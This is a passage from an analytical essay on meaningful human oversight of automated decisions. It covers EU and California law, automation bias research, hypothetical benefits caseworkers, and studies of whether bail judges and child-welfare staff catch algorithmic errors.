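California has adopted a fairly demanding definition. Its privacy regulator finalised rules on automated decision-making in July 2025, and businesses must follow them from January 2027. A human counts as involved only if she knows how to interpret the system's output, analyses it along with any other relevant information, and has the authority to make or change the decision. The rules don't cover public agencies, so they would help someone seeking a loan but not someone claiming a state benefit. On 30 September 2026 the governor also signed SB 947, a law on the use of automated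 systems to discipline and dismiss workers. Like the drivers Uber deactivated, dismissed workers can lose their income before they have had a chance to contest the decision.

The European Commission wants to loosen Article 22. Its November 2025 proposal, part of the Digital Omnibus package, would replace the "right not to be subject" to solely automated decisions with a list of situations in which deployers may make them. These are the same three situations that Article 22 already allows, so after SCHUFA the new wording might change little by itself. The proposed change to the contract exception would probably matter more, because an automated decision could then be necessary for a contract even if a human could make it.

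If an online lender could easily employ someone to assess applications, an applicant can currently argue that the lender has no need to leave the decision to software. The Commission's wording would remove that argument, although the applicant could still ask for human intervention afterwards. The amendment would affect benefits claimants less, because benefits agencies rely on legislation rather than contracts.

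The Council removed the amendment from its first compromise draft in February 2026. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, welcomed the deletion in its *Assessment of the first draft* and urged legislators not to reopen the article. The deletion may not have lasted. According to Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR*, by May a revised draft again contained a recital on automated decisions, which described a right not to be subject to them, with exceptions. MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026) reports that two European Parliament committees produced a joint draft in June that largely kept the safeguards from an earlier committee text.

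The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that the position keeps the GDPR's definition of personal data. On 25 October, Parliament still had no position, according to Rijo's *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (2026). The Council's position is not law, so Article 22 stays as it is until both institutions agree on a text.

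### Three borderline reviewers

Most overseers are more involved than the Dutch authority found Uber's to be, but less thorough than the authority's consultation draft recommends. Three hypothetical caseworkers reviewing the benefits agency's 400 flags can serve as examples.

**Anna sees only the score.** Hers is the easiest of the three cases. She has full authority to lift any flag, but her screen shows only a number between 0 and 100 and two buttons. Even with more time or authority, she couldn't tell from that screen that a claimant had sold a car. She fails the EU test because she cannot consider all the relevant data, and she would fail California's for much the same reason.

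Anna's case also shows why a court shouldn't just count overrides. If she felt uneasy about approving every flag and lifted a third of them at random, she would on average clear about 83 of the 250 people whom the system wrongly flagged and 50 of the 150 whom it rightly flagged. A third of the outcomes would then differ from the system's, so it would be harder to say that a flag leads to suspension in almost all cases. Yet nobody would have considered any claimant's circumstances.

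**Ben sees the whole file but has one minute for each flag.** He can review all 400 flags in 6 hours and 40 minutes, which suits an agency that wants to employ one reviewer for one day. At 15 minutes each, they would take him 100 hours. The Dutch authority says that less time makes a review less meaningful, but it sets no minimum because the time needed depends on the decision.

That seems right, although it makes the rule hard to apply. If a heating grant has a fixed income limit and the file contains a recent payslip, a minute may be enough to check the decision. If the system flags possible fraud based on two years of bank transfers, Ben can't do much more in that time than glance at the first page. A court should probably treat the fraud suspension as solely automated, even though Ben is competent, has every document and is allowed to override the system. It might reach the opposite conclusion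 about the grant.

The agency could help Ben by letting him set difficult files aside. He would then have a minute to spot a problem, and someone else would have longer to resolve it. But if he has to clear 400 flags by the evening and setting one aside counts against his target, he has little authority in practice.

**Carla may override the system but never has.** She has the file, the training and enough time to review each flag. Her record could mean that the system is excellent, that she defers to it, or that she fears her manager's reaction. The Dutch authority's draft says that overseers should actually overrule the system when necessary, so whether she counts as having taken part depends on whether overruling it was ever necessary.

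Carla's perfect record of agreement looks more suspicious the more flags she has seen and the more often they are wrong. If one flag in a hundred is wrong, and errors occur independently, there is a 37% chance that 100 flags contain no errors, so she could have done her job perfectly and had nothing to correct. The chance that 1,000 flags contain no errors is about 1 in 23,000, so by then she has almost certainly confirmed a wrong one. In the benefits office, where more than six in ten flags are wrong, the same record would look suspicious after one morning.

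Confirming some wrong flags doesn't prove that Carla's reviews were token, since a diligent person can miss things. A court could ask her to explain a few of the decisions, or look for notes she made before confirming them. If she had checked pay records and telephoned claimants, she took part in the decisions even though she never changed one. If she left only a record of clicks, SCHUFA suggests that the system's flag was itself the decision. Under the Amsterdam court's approach, the agency would have to produce the evidence, but a claimant would first have to suspect a problem, and a token review looks the same from the outside as a careful one.

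## Whether overseers notice wrong outputs

A caseworker who takes every review seriously can still confirm a flag that she should have lifted. To see that the money from the sale of a claimant's car was not wages, she needs evidence from outside the system, such as a bank statement showing one large payment from a private buyer. She also needs enough skill to recognise what the payment is, and she has to be alert when she reaches that line. Without some reason to doubt the flag, she may never open the statement.

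Of the three hypothetical reviewers, Anna did not have the evidence and Ben did not have time to examine it. Carla had both, so if she confirmed wrong flags, she may have stopped doubting the system. Giving her more time or more documents might not change that.

### Following the system, or its silence

Automation bias, which the AI Act expects overseers to watch for in themselves, leads to two kinds of mistake. According to the standard definition quoted in *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a 2024 study of hiring, a person makes a commission error when she follows a wrong output and an omission error when she misses a problem because the system did not detect it. The caseworker makes a commission error if she confirms the flag on the car sale. She makes an omission error if she pays an unflagged claim even though she has payslips from an undeclared second job in front of her.

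The idea of automation bias comes from research on pilots. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) describes a 1992 simulator study in which an automated checklist wrongly advised pilots to shut down the engine that was not on fire. Three quarters of them did so, although the cockpit instruments contradicted the advice. A quarter of pilots with a traditional checklist made the same mistake. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, who ran simulator experiments around the turn of the century, thought that people use automation to save effort. *Black Box Warning* quotes Skitka and colleagues, who argue that automated cues make people less likely to look for other information or to think through all the information they have.

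Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed this research in 2010 and put more weight on excessive trust. They found that automation bias tends to grow when a system recommends a particular action and shrink when it only helps with the analysis. People are also least likely to catch errors when the system is usually reliable, they are doing several things at once and their shift is nearly over, according to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*. A benefits office near the end of the day could easily meet all of these conditions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that automation bias persists with new AI tools, although its size seems to depend on the task, the interface and who is accountable for the result.

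Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish a weak form of the bias, in which a person follows the output without looking at contrary evidence within her reach, from a strong form, in which she looks at the evidence and follows the output anyway. Evidence is within her reach only if someone with her training could recognise it with reasonable effort, so they do not count errors caused by an unreasonable workload as bias. On this account, much of what Ben misses in his one minute per file is the agency's doing rather than bias on his part.

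They regard the weak form as a kind of negligence. The strong form troubles them more, because a person who defers in this way gives up her own judgement in a role that requires it. The claimant loses her money either way, but an agency could address the weak form by making sure that caseworkers open the file, which would do nothing about the strong form.

In their example of the weak form, 120 final-year medical students prescribed drugs in a simulated system. In the simpler cases, wrong advice increased omission errors by a third and commission errors by two thirds, partly because students checked less of the information that would have shown the advice was wrong. In their example of the strong form, 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with AI. In 67 of 560 estimates, the experts dropped their own figure for a conflicting one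 from the AI. This improved the estimate 29 times and replaced a correct judgement with a wrong one 38 times (about 7% of all estimates). Time pressure did not make these wrong changes more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger.

Those experts may not have been biased. Someone who is unsure of her own estimate may reasonably defer to a system she knows is usually right. Jovchevski and colleagues respond that people trust a system too much whenever they rely on it more than its performance warrants, however unsure they feel. They imagine a loan officer who thinks an applicant with irregular earnings is probably creditworthy. He knows that the scoring system was trained on data with too few gig workers, yet he accepts its high-risk label because the system has worked well for him in the past.

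The loan officer seems biased, because he had a specific reason to distrust that score. The evidence of bias is weaker for the pathologists. Their changes of mind did slightly more harm than good, but these figures don't show that they could have told the bad suggestions from the good ones.

A trust game that Jovchevski and colleagues also cite is better evidence for the strong form. Players decided whether to cooperate with a stranger after seeing how that person had behaved before. Among those who thought the stranger very likely to let them down, 6% cooperated when they received no advice, compared with 44% when they received advice to cooperate that was labelled as coming from an AI. Advice that supposedly came from a human expert had no significant effect.

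### Mistakes in plain sight

Overseers should be most likely to catch an error when the correct answer is in front of them. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) tested this with 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw a pupil's exercise in a familiar subject, a list showing which of its five answers were right, and a mark of 5 out of 10. The mark was always wrong, because the pupil had either four right answers and deserved an 8 or one right answer and deserved a 2. The researchers randomly told teachers that the 5 came from a colleague or from an AI system, then asked what mark the work should get.

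When the pupil deserved an 8, teachers who believed a colleague had given the 5 ended up about 1.4 points from the fair mark on average, compared with about 1.6 points for teachers who believed an AI had given it. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, Goulas and colleagues estimated that the AI label increased the distance from the fair mark by 0.3 points, or 22%. When the pupil deserved a 2, the label made no significant difference.

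The teachers deferred to the AI only when its marks were too low. This pattern is troubling for the people affected, because a mark that is too low, like a wrong suspension of benefits, denies someone what she has earned. If caseworkers behaved the same way, a benefits office might catch the system's generous mistakes and let its harsh ones through. But nobody has shown that they do, and one marking exercise is weak evidence for predicting it.

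The AI label also explains only a small part of the teachers' error. The original mark was three points off, and teachers given a human colleague's mark still left nearly half of that error uncorrected. They did even worse when the pupil deserved a 2, missing the fair mark by about 1.9 points. Perhaps people drift towards any number that somebody has already written down. But every teacher saw a 5, so the experiment cannot show how close they would have come without seeing a mark first.

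Goulas and colleagues attribute most of the label's effect to a belief that the AI was competent. This explanation is doubtful because they asked about competence only after the teachers had given their marks, and the teachers rated the AI as less able than a human colleague, whether the mark was harsh or lenient. "Distrust didn't make them more vigilant," Megalokonomou said in an interview reported by Dolan (2026) in *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*. Caseworkers who distrust their software may likewise be no better at catching its errors.

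Knowing about technology did not protect teachers either. The effect appeared among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree, taught humanities or felt confident with technology. In each case, it was close to zero among the other teachers. Some of these comparisons are too imprecise to rely on, but they don't support the idea that an agency can solve the problem by choosing overseers who are good with computers.

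Professional experience helps more. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they thought was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to win the radiologists' confidence, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. With wrong suggestions, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced.

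### Mistakes the file does not show

Teachers and radiologists could in principle have found the right answer in the material in front of them, but many overseers can't. Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, asked 292 people in Switzerland, most of them students, to predict how American school pupils had done in a national maths test. Participants saw nine facts about each pupil, including family background, favourite subject and career plans, along with a prediction from either a statistical model or another person. They knew that both sources were off by 15 to 20 percentiles on average. A randomly chosen group of 184 could adjust the predictions before submitting them, and they earned more if their predictions were accurate.

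The further a prediction was from the truth, the less likely these participants were to adjust it, and when they did adjust a very wrong one, they changed it by less. This was true of predictions from both the model and other people. Participants also followed the model more closely than other people, although the researchers had picked human predictions almost identical to the model's.

The participants may have missed the wrong predictions because they lacked the information to spot them, not because they were careless. A model makes its largest mistakes about people who are unlike others with the same profile, such as a pupil from a poor family with modest plans whose brilliance at maths isn't in the profile. Someone who reads the same nine facts as the model will probably find its prediction reasonable in the cases where it is furthest off.

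The claimant with the car is in a similar position if the caseworker's file contains only the income figures that the system used. In those figures, her large payment looks like wages. This is a problem for the argument from individual judgement, which relies on overseers to notice people whom the rules and data do not fit. Overseers can do so only if they have information that the system lacks, and often it is the claimant who has that information.

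An overseer might still discover a fault by seeing how her decisions turn out. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) gave 105 physicians that opportunity in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*. Each physician treated 60 fictitious patients, and an AI had supposedly classified half of them as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as not very sensitive. The classification was worthless, because every patient had a 70% chance of recovery with the drug and a 20% chance without it, whatever the label. The physicians learned after every decision whether the patient had recovered.

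The physicians gave the drug to 89% of the patients with the favourable label and 56% of the others. Afterwards they rated its effectiveness at 70 out of 100 for the first group and 51 for the second, though the correct rating for both was 50. In a second experiment, the drug did not help any patient, but the physicians did not realise this.

Vinas and colleagues suggest that the labels changed what the physicians saw. A physician who expects the drug to work on certain patients gives it to them more often, so she sees more of them recover, and the label seems right. The same could happen in a fraud team. If investigators spend two days on each flagged claim and ten minutes on each unflagged one, they will find more irregularities among the flagged claims even if the flags are random. The physicians saw sixty quick, clear outcomes, whereas a caseworker who confirms a wrong suspension may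 hear nothing more about it, particularly if the claimant doesn't appeal.

### A system that gets worse

Some faults appear only after a system has worked well for months, for instance when an employer changes its payroll format and the system starts to misread it. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) studied whether physicians notice such a decline. The researchers asked 48 participants, 18 of them final-year medical students, to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with help from an AI. They told participants that the AI had been 96% accurate in tests, but its recommendations were right for 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. For the last ten, the pictures of the sound waves also did not match the sound.

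The participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Every recommendation in the last block was wrong and there were only two possible answers, so 58% is also the rate at which they detected wrong recommendations. That is close to the 60% assumed earlier for the caseworker in the benefits office, but random guessing would have scored about 50%.

After the experiment, only six of the 48 participants mentioned on their own that the AI had become less reliable, and 18 did so when the researchers asked directly about changes. One reason may be that they doubted themselves before they doubted the AI. Half of the participants classified each recording alone before they saw the AI's answer. The accuracy of these first answers held steady, but participants' confidence in them dropped sooner than their trust in the AI did. Schlicker and colleagues treat this finding as tentative.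 If it holds up, overseers can have the right answer, see that the system disagrees, and conclude that their own judgement is getting worse.

The decline was much steeper than most real declines, and the participants had only ten recordings at each level of reliability to help them notice it. A slower decline would give overseers more cases to learn from, but each change would be smaller and easier to miss. The participants also could not examine a patient or ask a colleague.

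### Judging the case before seeing the output

If a written number pulls people towards it, one remedy might be to have the overseer decide before seeing the system's answer. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) cites two earlier experiments that support this. In one, people had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in a meal. They chose better, and followed wrong AI advice less often, if they had answered once before seeing the advice. In the other, people estimated whether defendants would miss their court date or be arrested again, and they did best if they made an estimate both before and after seeing the algorithm's.

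Agudo and colleagues tested 150 laypeople in Spain, who read witness statements about three crimes and rated each defendant's probability of guilt as low, medium or high. They also saw assessments supposedly made by an AI, and the one for the third case contradicted the statements. Of the people who judged the third case before seeing this wrong assessment, 66% were correct, compared with 37% of those who saw it first.

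Deciding first gave no statistically significant advantage once people saw the AI's assessment and had to confirm or modify it. At that step, only 43% of those who had decided first gave the right answer, compared with 34% of those who had seen the AI's assessment from the start. A second experiment, with 260 people and nine cases, gave the same result. Only about three in ten people in either group corrected all three of the AI's errors, although the researchers had removed the ambiguous statements to make the cases easier.

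In the study of heart sounds, classifying the recordings before seeing the AI's answers did not help overall and may have done harm. When all the AI's answers were wrong, participants who had classified the recordings first gave the right final answer 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answers first. Each group had only 24 people, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but the researchers had predicted a gap in the opposite direction.

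A 2021 pilot study of general practitioners, *Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights*, found a similar result. The doctors diagnosed skin lesions, saw what they thought was an AI's opinion, and then diagnosed them again. When that opinion was wrong, the share of correct diagnoses fell by 24 percentage points, while the doctors' confidence rose by nearly 6 points.

So deciding first gives the overseer an independent view but does not make her stick to it. That fits the strong form of automation bias better than the weak one, since these people had plainly looked at the evidence. But if Carla had to record her view before the flag appeared, a court could see how often she had disagreed with the system and then given way, and the file would show that a person had thought the claimant was entitled to her money.

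### Overseers who did catch errors

Many people in the same literature rejected bad advice, though they did not always reach the right answer. In the first experiment by Agudo and colleagues, only 25 of the 150 participants accepted the AI's wrong verdict. Another 58 reached the correct verdict, and the remaining 67 must have chosen "medium", the only other option. A caseworker might similarly take a claimant off the suspension list but refer her for further investigation, which spares her the worst outcome without clearing her.

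*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the United States Military Academy with the general public and found that they followed wrong advice at rates of 9.0% in one sample and 3.9% in the other. The effect of wrong advice was also small in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a 2025 study of people reading X-rays. Wrong AI feedback lowered accuracy by 4.8 percentage points overall and by 9.6 points among students. Correct feedback raised it by 13.4 points.

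In *Large language model assistance for report-based carotid plaque AHA classification*, a 2026 study of reports on diseased neck arteries, junior physicians went from a right answer to a wrong one in only 33 of 800 readings when a language model helped them. Their most common error fell from 88 cases to 21. Both results are good for patients, but they don't show how often the physicians caught the model's mistakes, because the 800 readings include those in which the model was right. Losing 33 right answers would be a dismal result if the model had been wrong in 50 readings, but an excellent one if it had been wrong in 400.

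The most encouraging evidence comes from doctors' ordinary practice, with real patients and no experimenter watching. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of electrocardiograms, recordings of the heart's electrical activity, that software had wrongly read as showing an irregular rhythm called atrial fibrillation. Clinicians caught about three quarters of these errors but accepted the rest, and about one in ten of the patients received unnecessary drugs as a result.

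These clinicians had an advantage over Sele and Chugunova's students because they could read the tracing themselves. What people know about a system's record may also matter. Agudo and colleagues describe a study in which people predicted whether defendants would reoffend, then saw a computer's prediction. They knew the program was right only 68% of the time, and they changed their minds in only a minority of cases. The radiologists, by contrast, had just seen ten correct suggestions in a row, and the physicians listening to heart sounds had been told that their AI was 96% accurate.

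Overseers seem to do better when they have their own evidence and a realistic idea of how often the system fails, though the studies differ in too many ways to prove it. Sele and Chugunova's participants knew about the errors and still couldn't find them, so knowing that the system makes errors is probably not enough without evidence to check it against. In the benefits office, a caseworker who knows how many of the flags are wrong and can see the bank statements has a reasonable chance of finding the car sale.

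Overseers can also be more likely to doubt a system's outputs about some people than about others. Agudo and colleagues mention an experiment in which participants were more inclined to follow an algorithm when it rated a Black defendant as high-risk or a white defendant as low-risk. This is selective adherence, which means following a system's advice when it matches one's prior views and discounting it otherwise. A caseworker who does this might override the system often and seem independent, yet fail to question its outputs against claimants she already suspects.

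### From the laboratory to the office

Experiments can show what causes people to miss errors. Goulas and colleagues gave teachers identical work with randomly assigned labels, so the label must have caused the difference between the groups. An office's own records could not establish this as clearly. Laboratory studies also show that overseers miss errors even when they have time, no pressure from a manager and the right answer in view, so it is hard to blame every failure in real offices on poor working conditions.

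These experiments do not show how many wrong flags a particular agency's caseworkers will catch, partly because its system may err at a different rate. Experimenters need plenty of wrong outputs to measure anything, so participants met errors in 12 of 40 mammograms, a third of the criminal cases and all of the last ten heart recordings. An official may see one error in a hundred files, after weeks in which the system was right, and the research on complacency suggests that she would be worse at catching it. She might do better in an office with as many wrong flags as the invented office.

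Officials also have different motives from the Greek teachers, whose reward was a €0.50 donation to charity for each completed survey and whose marks affected nobody's school career. A caseworker who knows that a family could lose its rent money may check more carefully, but she may also have 400 files to clear and a manager who counts overrides against her. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that organisations contribute to automation bias, as do software design and individual psychology. Experiments on people working alone at a screen leave out most of the organisation's influence. They also usually give participants no way to ring the claimant and ask about the payment, though a phone call may be the best tool a caseworker has.

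Laux and Ruschemeier also point out that proving automation bias in a real decision requires knowing what the unbiased decision would have been. Researchers know this in experiments because they planted the errors. For many official decisions nobody knows, and sometimes there may be no single right answer.

This makes figures from real offices hard to interpret. Agudo and colleagues contrast their participants, most of whom rejected the AI's wrong verdicts, with officials in Catalonia who use a system called RisCanvi to assess whether prisoners will reoffend. The officials disagree with it only 3.2% of the time, although just 18% of the prisoners it rates as high-risk go on to reoffend. They may be rubber-stamping its ratings, but they may also have had good reasons to agree. A "high-risk" prisoner need not be more likely than not to reoffend, and a group in which 18% reoffend could still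 be much riskier than the other prisoners.

Finally, most of these experiments concern commission errors. *What is Human in Judgment?* could not test omission errors, because its participants could not correct anything until the experimenters showed them something to react to. Yet an overseer's failure to intervene can matter as much as her approval, and a detection rate measured on flagged cases does not cover the people whom a system wrongly passes over.

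## Whether overrides make decisions better

An overseer who finds some of a system's errors may still make its decisions worse overall, because she also changes some outputs that were right.

### Counting both kinds of mistake

Let e be the share of a system's flags that are wrong, d the share of those that the overseer lifts (her detection rate), and f the share of right flags that she lifts (her wrongful override rate). Her reviews lower the total number of errors only if

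e × d > (1 − e) × f

The left side is the share of all flags that she corrects, and the right side is the share that she spoils. Suppose a caseworker reviews 1,000 flagged claims, lifting 40% of the wrong flags and 2% of the right ones. What she achieves depends heavily on how good the system is:

| Wrong flags before review | People spared a wrongful suspension | Correct flags dropped | Errors after review |
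|---|---|---|---|
| 200 (e = 20%) | 80 | 16 | 136 |
| 50 (e = 5%) | 20 | 19 | 49 |
| 10 (e = 1%) | 4 | about 20 | about 26 |

With 50 wrong flags, her work barely changes the total number of errors. With 10, she more than doubles it, although she reviews files just as well. To break even, she has to be 19 times as likely to lift a wrong flag as a right one when 5% of flags are wrong, and 99 times as likely when 1% are wrong. If she lifted flags at random, d and f would be equal, and she would reduce errors only if more than half of the flags were wrong.

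These totals count both kinds of error equally, but a wrongful suspension usually damages a claimant's autonomy more than wrongly dropping a flag damages anyone's. If a wrongful suspension is at least five times as bad, the caseworker does more good than harm even when only 1% of flags are wrong.

But the agency might protect claimants better without her. In the last row of the table, she lifts about 24 flags, four of which are wrong. The agency could instead raise the threshold enough to remove the 24 lowest-scoring flags. If more than four of those are wrong, the higher threshold protects more claimants than she does, and it takes no staff time. At 15 minutes a flag, her reviews take 250 hours, or more than 60 hours for each wrongly flagged claimant she spares. The agency could use those hours to hear appeals.

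### Hiring and lending with a biased system

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, tested whether professionals correct a system that discriminates (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). The researchers first recruited 528 people in Italy and Germany to act as applicants. Each applicant added up numbers for five minutes, as a stand-in for a job. Each also received a €4.30 loan, which tripled in value, and decided how much to repay.

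The researchers trained systems on the results to predict who would add well or repay generously. The "generic" systems used gender and nationality as well as age, education, income and an interview score, and they strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The "fair" systems left out gender and nationality.

In the summer of 2023, 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking chose whom to hire or lend to. Of these, 460 decided alone, 474 saw grades from a fair system and 477 saw grades from a generic one. Each person chose between two applicants 12 times, and their pay depended on how well a chosen applicant had done. The researchers told those who saw grades which kind of system had produced them, and warned users of the generic system that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

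The professionals followed the fair and the discriminatory systems equally often, but neither very closely. They chose the applicant the system recommended only about 55% of the time, even when the two applicants' grades were as far apart as possible.

Overriding the systems did not improve participants' choices. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025) report in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* that bankers who decided alone got back 109 units on a loan of 100, about what they would have got by choosing at random. Bankers with the generic system got back 110, but would have got 120 by always following it. Those with the fair system got back 107, but would have got 115 by always following it. The hiring results were similar. These figures may overstate how well the systems perform, because the researchers did not test the systems on a separate group of applicants.

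Professionals who decided alone tended to favour women and Germans. The fair system removed the preference for women, but German professionals still tended to pass over Italians. With the generic system, professionals chose Italians less often. According to the conference paper, this system also turned the bias against men into a bias against women. In the longer report, that reversal appears mainly among male professionals.

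The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Centre's own summary, concludes that human oversight alone cannot prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it. The results support the claim about prevention, but the professionals followed the generic system so loosely that they probably discriminated less against women than it would have done alone. They did not distinguish its biased recommendations from its accurate ones, so their overrides reduced the effect of both.

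An auditor who looked only at how often these professionals disagreed with the system might have thought the oversight was working well. Asking the professionals would not have helped either, because they rated both kinds of system as equally fair, and those who said they relied on the system did not follow it more often.

The professionals in the experiment had little information on which to base their judgement. They saw only the six facts about each applicant that the generic system used, and they could not ask questions. In follow-up interviews, 13 of them said they could judge individual cases better than AI could, which may be true in their real jobs. They also saw themselves as representing their employers and showed no willingness to challenge company guidelines. This weakens the argument from non-domination, which relies on overseers to restrain the organisations they work for.

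### Whose cases get overridden

An overseer can catch errors much more often for some people than for others, and her average detection rate won't show the difference. The caseworker who lifts 20 of 50 wrong flags might lift 15 of the 25 on claimants she finds respectable and only 5 of the 25 on everyone else. Selective adherence, or trusting advice mainly when it fits one's own views, would produce this pattern.

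An experiment by Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc, cited by Gaudeul and colleagues, tested directly for automation bias. Participants saw a prediction of how well a teacher would perform, along with evidence that contradicted it. They did not follow an algorithm's prediction more readily than a human expert's, so the researchers found no automation bias. But participants were more inclined to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. This happened with both human and algorithmic advice, so the fault lay in how people use advice.

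Gaudeul and colleagues think the professionals in their study similarly overrode the fair system to favour the kinds of applicant they already preferred, but the evidence for this is weaker. The professionals' stated preferences affected their choices about as much without a system as with one, so they may just have brought their usual biases to the task.

Selective overrides by judges can deprive people of their liberty. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) summarises Alex Albright's study of bail decisions in Kentucky, where the racial gap in incarceration grew after judges began to receive risk scores. The gap grew partly because judges in whiter counties followed the scores more closely. Judges also overrode low and moderate ratings more often for Black defendants than for white ones, and these overrides reduced the benefit Black defendants got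 from such ratings.

Overseers sometimes err on the lenient side. De-Arteaga and colleagues also describe a study from Maryland, where human error had produced some wrong sentencing recommendations. Judges tended to discount mistakenly high recommendations, but went along with mistakenly low ones for violent offences. The Greek teachers who marked schoolwork erred on the harsh side, deferring to an AI when its marks were too low. A lawmaker who wants oversight to protect the people affected cannot assume that overseers will favour them.

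### Judges and risk scores

Many American bail judges see a risk score before deciding whether a defendant goes home or stays in jail before trial. It is hard to tell whether they improve on the score, because nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released.

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, estimated how often defendants would have missed court or been arrested again if the algorithm had decided alone. They studied a large city on the American east coast that assigned cases to judges more or less at random, so lenient and strict judges saw similar defendants. From the behaviour of people whom lenient judges released, the researchers could therefore infer how the people whom strict judges jailed would probably have behaved. The data run from October 2016 to March 2020, according to a summary by the American research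 organisation NBER, *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*.

Each judge was compared with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate. A judge who releases more people because she thinks needless detention is a grave wrong is not scored lower for it, because the algorithm has to release the same share. This is the same test as comparing the caseworker's decisions with those a higher threshold would produce.

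Ninety per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70% would have done better by choosing at random. On average, the judges' discretion raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. Since the number of people released was the same, the judges must also have jailed more people who would have come to court and not been arrested again.

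The other 10% of judges beat the algorithm on accuracy and fairness. They overrode it about as often as their colleagues, and for defendants with similar recorded characteristics, so the two groups seem to have differed in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the better judges said they gave more weight to defendants' mental health, substance abuse and finances, while their colleagues gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges were also more likely to jail low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release.

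The better judges resembled the rest in experience, politics and demographics, although they were far less likely to have worked in law enforcement. A city would therefore struggle to identify them in advance. A defendant cannot choose her judge, so she has about a one in ten chance of getting one whose decisions are likely to improve on the score.

Research on other judges gives less reason to prefer the algorithm. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) reports a randomised trial in which risk recommendations did not make a judge's decisions about cash bail more accurate. Replacing the judge with the risk score, which was a real tool, made the decisions less accurate. So did replacing the judge with a language model, though that 2024 result is a poor guide to current models. In *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, Imai, Jiang and colleagues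 (2020) analysed a randomised trial of a pretrial score and found that it had little overall effect on the judge's decisions or on what defendants did afterwards.

These findings may all be correct, since courts use different scores and have different judges. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre, 2026) reviews the literature and concludes that decision aids have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. If so, many judges decide much as they would without a score. The algorithm then gives defendants little protection against a bad judge. It also influences decisions so little that defendants have little need for a judge to protect them from its errors.

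Angelova and colleagues also cite similarly mixed results from other professions. Hiring managers who often overrode recommendations ended up with worse employees. When doctors departed from guidelines for treating an irregular heartbeat, differences between patients usually did not justify it. But doctors and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less than other people do, perhaps because doctors know when a guideline does not fit.

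### The child welfare hotline

The best evidence that officials can correct a system comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where hotline staff decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 they began seeing a risk score from 1 to 20 for most reports. If the predicted risk of a child ending up in care was especially high, the report was labelled "mandatory", and staff needed a supervisor's approval to leave it uninvestigated.

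The county later discovered that a technical fault had fed the model wrong data, often zeros where a family's history should have been, so some of the scores staff saw were too low or too high. De-Arteaga and colleagues worked out what the scores should have been and examined 11,802 reports in which staff had been free to decide.

Staff recognised many of the scores that were too low. When the screen showed a score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of the reports that should have scored higher, compared with about 30% of the others. They seem to have been right to do so, since more than half of the investigations into these underestimated reports led the county to offer the family services, compared with 15% of the other investigations in that range. Staff therefore avoided many potential omission errors, which laboratory studies seldom test.

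Staff were less successful when scores were too high, and except at the very top of the scale they showed no clear ability to spot these errors. They investigated 57% of the reports labelled mandatory by mistake, compared with 66% of all reports with that label. Rejecting a correct label was not necessarily a mistake, since the county might have investigated the same family a month earlier.

So the staff did more for children the system had missed than for parents it had wrongly flagged. Both matter to autonomy, but laws on human oversight are mostly meant to protect people like the parents, who want the state to leave them alone unless it has good reason to intervene.

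De-Arteaga and colleagues defined an error as a difference between the score staff saw and the score the model should have produced. A correctly calculated score can still be wrong about a particular child, and the study does not show how often staff notice that. Such errors are probably harder to catch than miscalculated scores. When the fault replaced a family's history with zeros, staff could still find the real history in the county's records, and they had also heard the call. These staff had also learned to make the decisions before the score existed, so staff hired later might do worse.

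The Kentucky pattern did not appear in Allegheny, where De-Arteaga and colleagues found no sign that staff worsened existing racial disparities by following the score more readily for one race.

### People, software and both together

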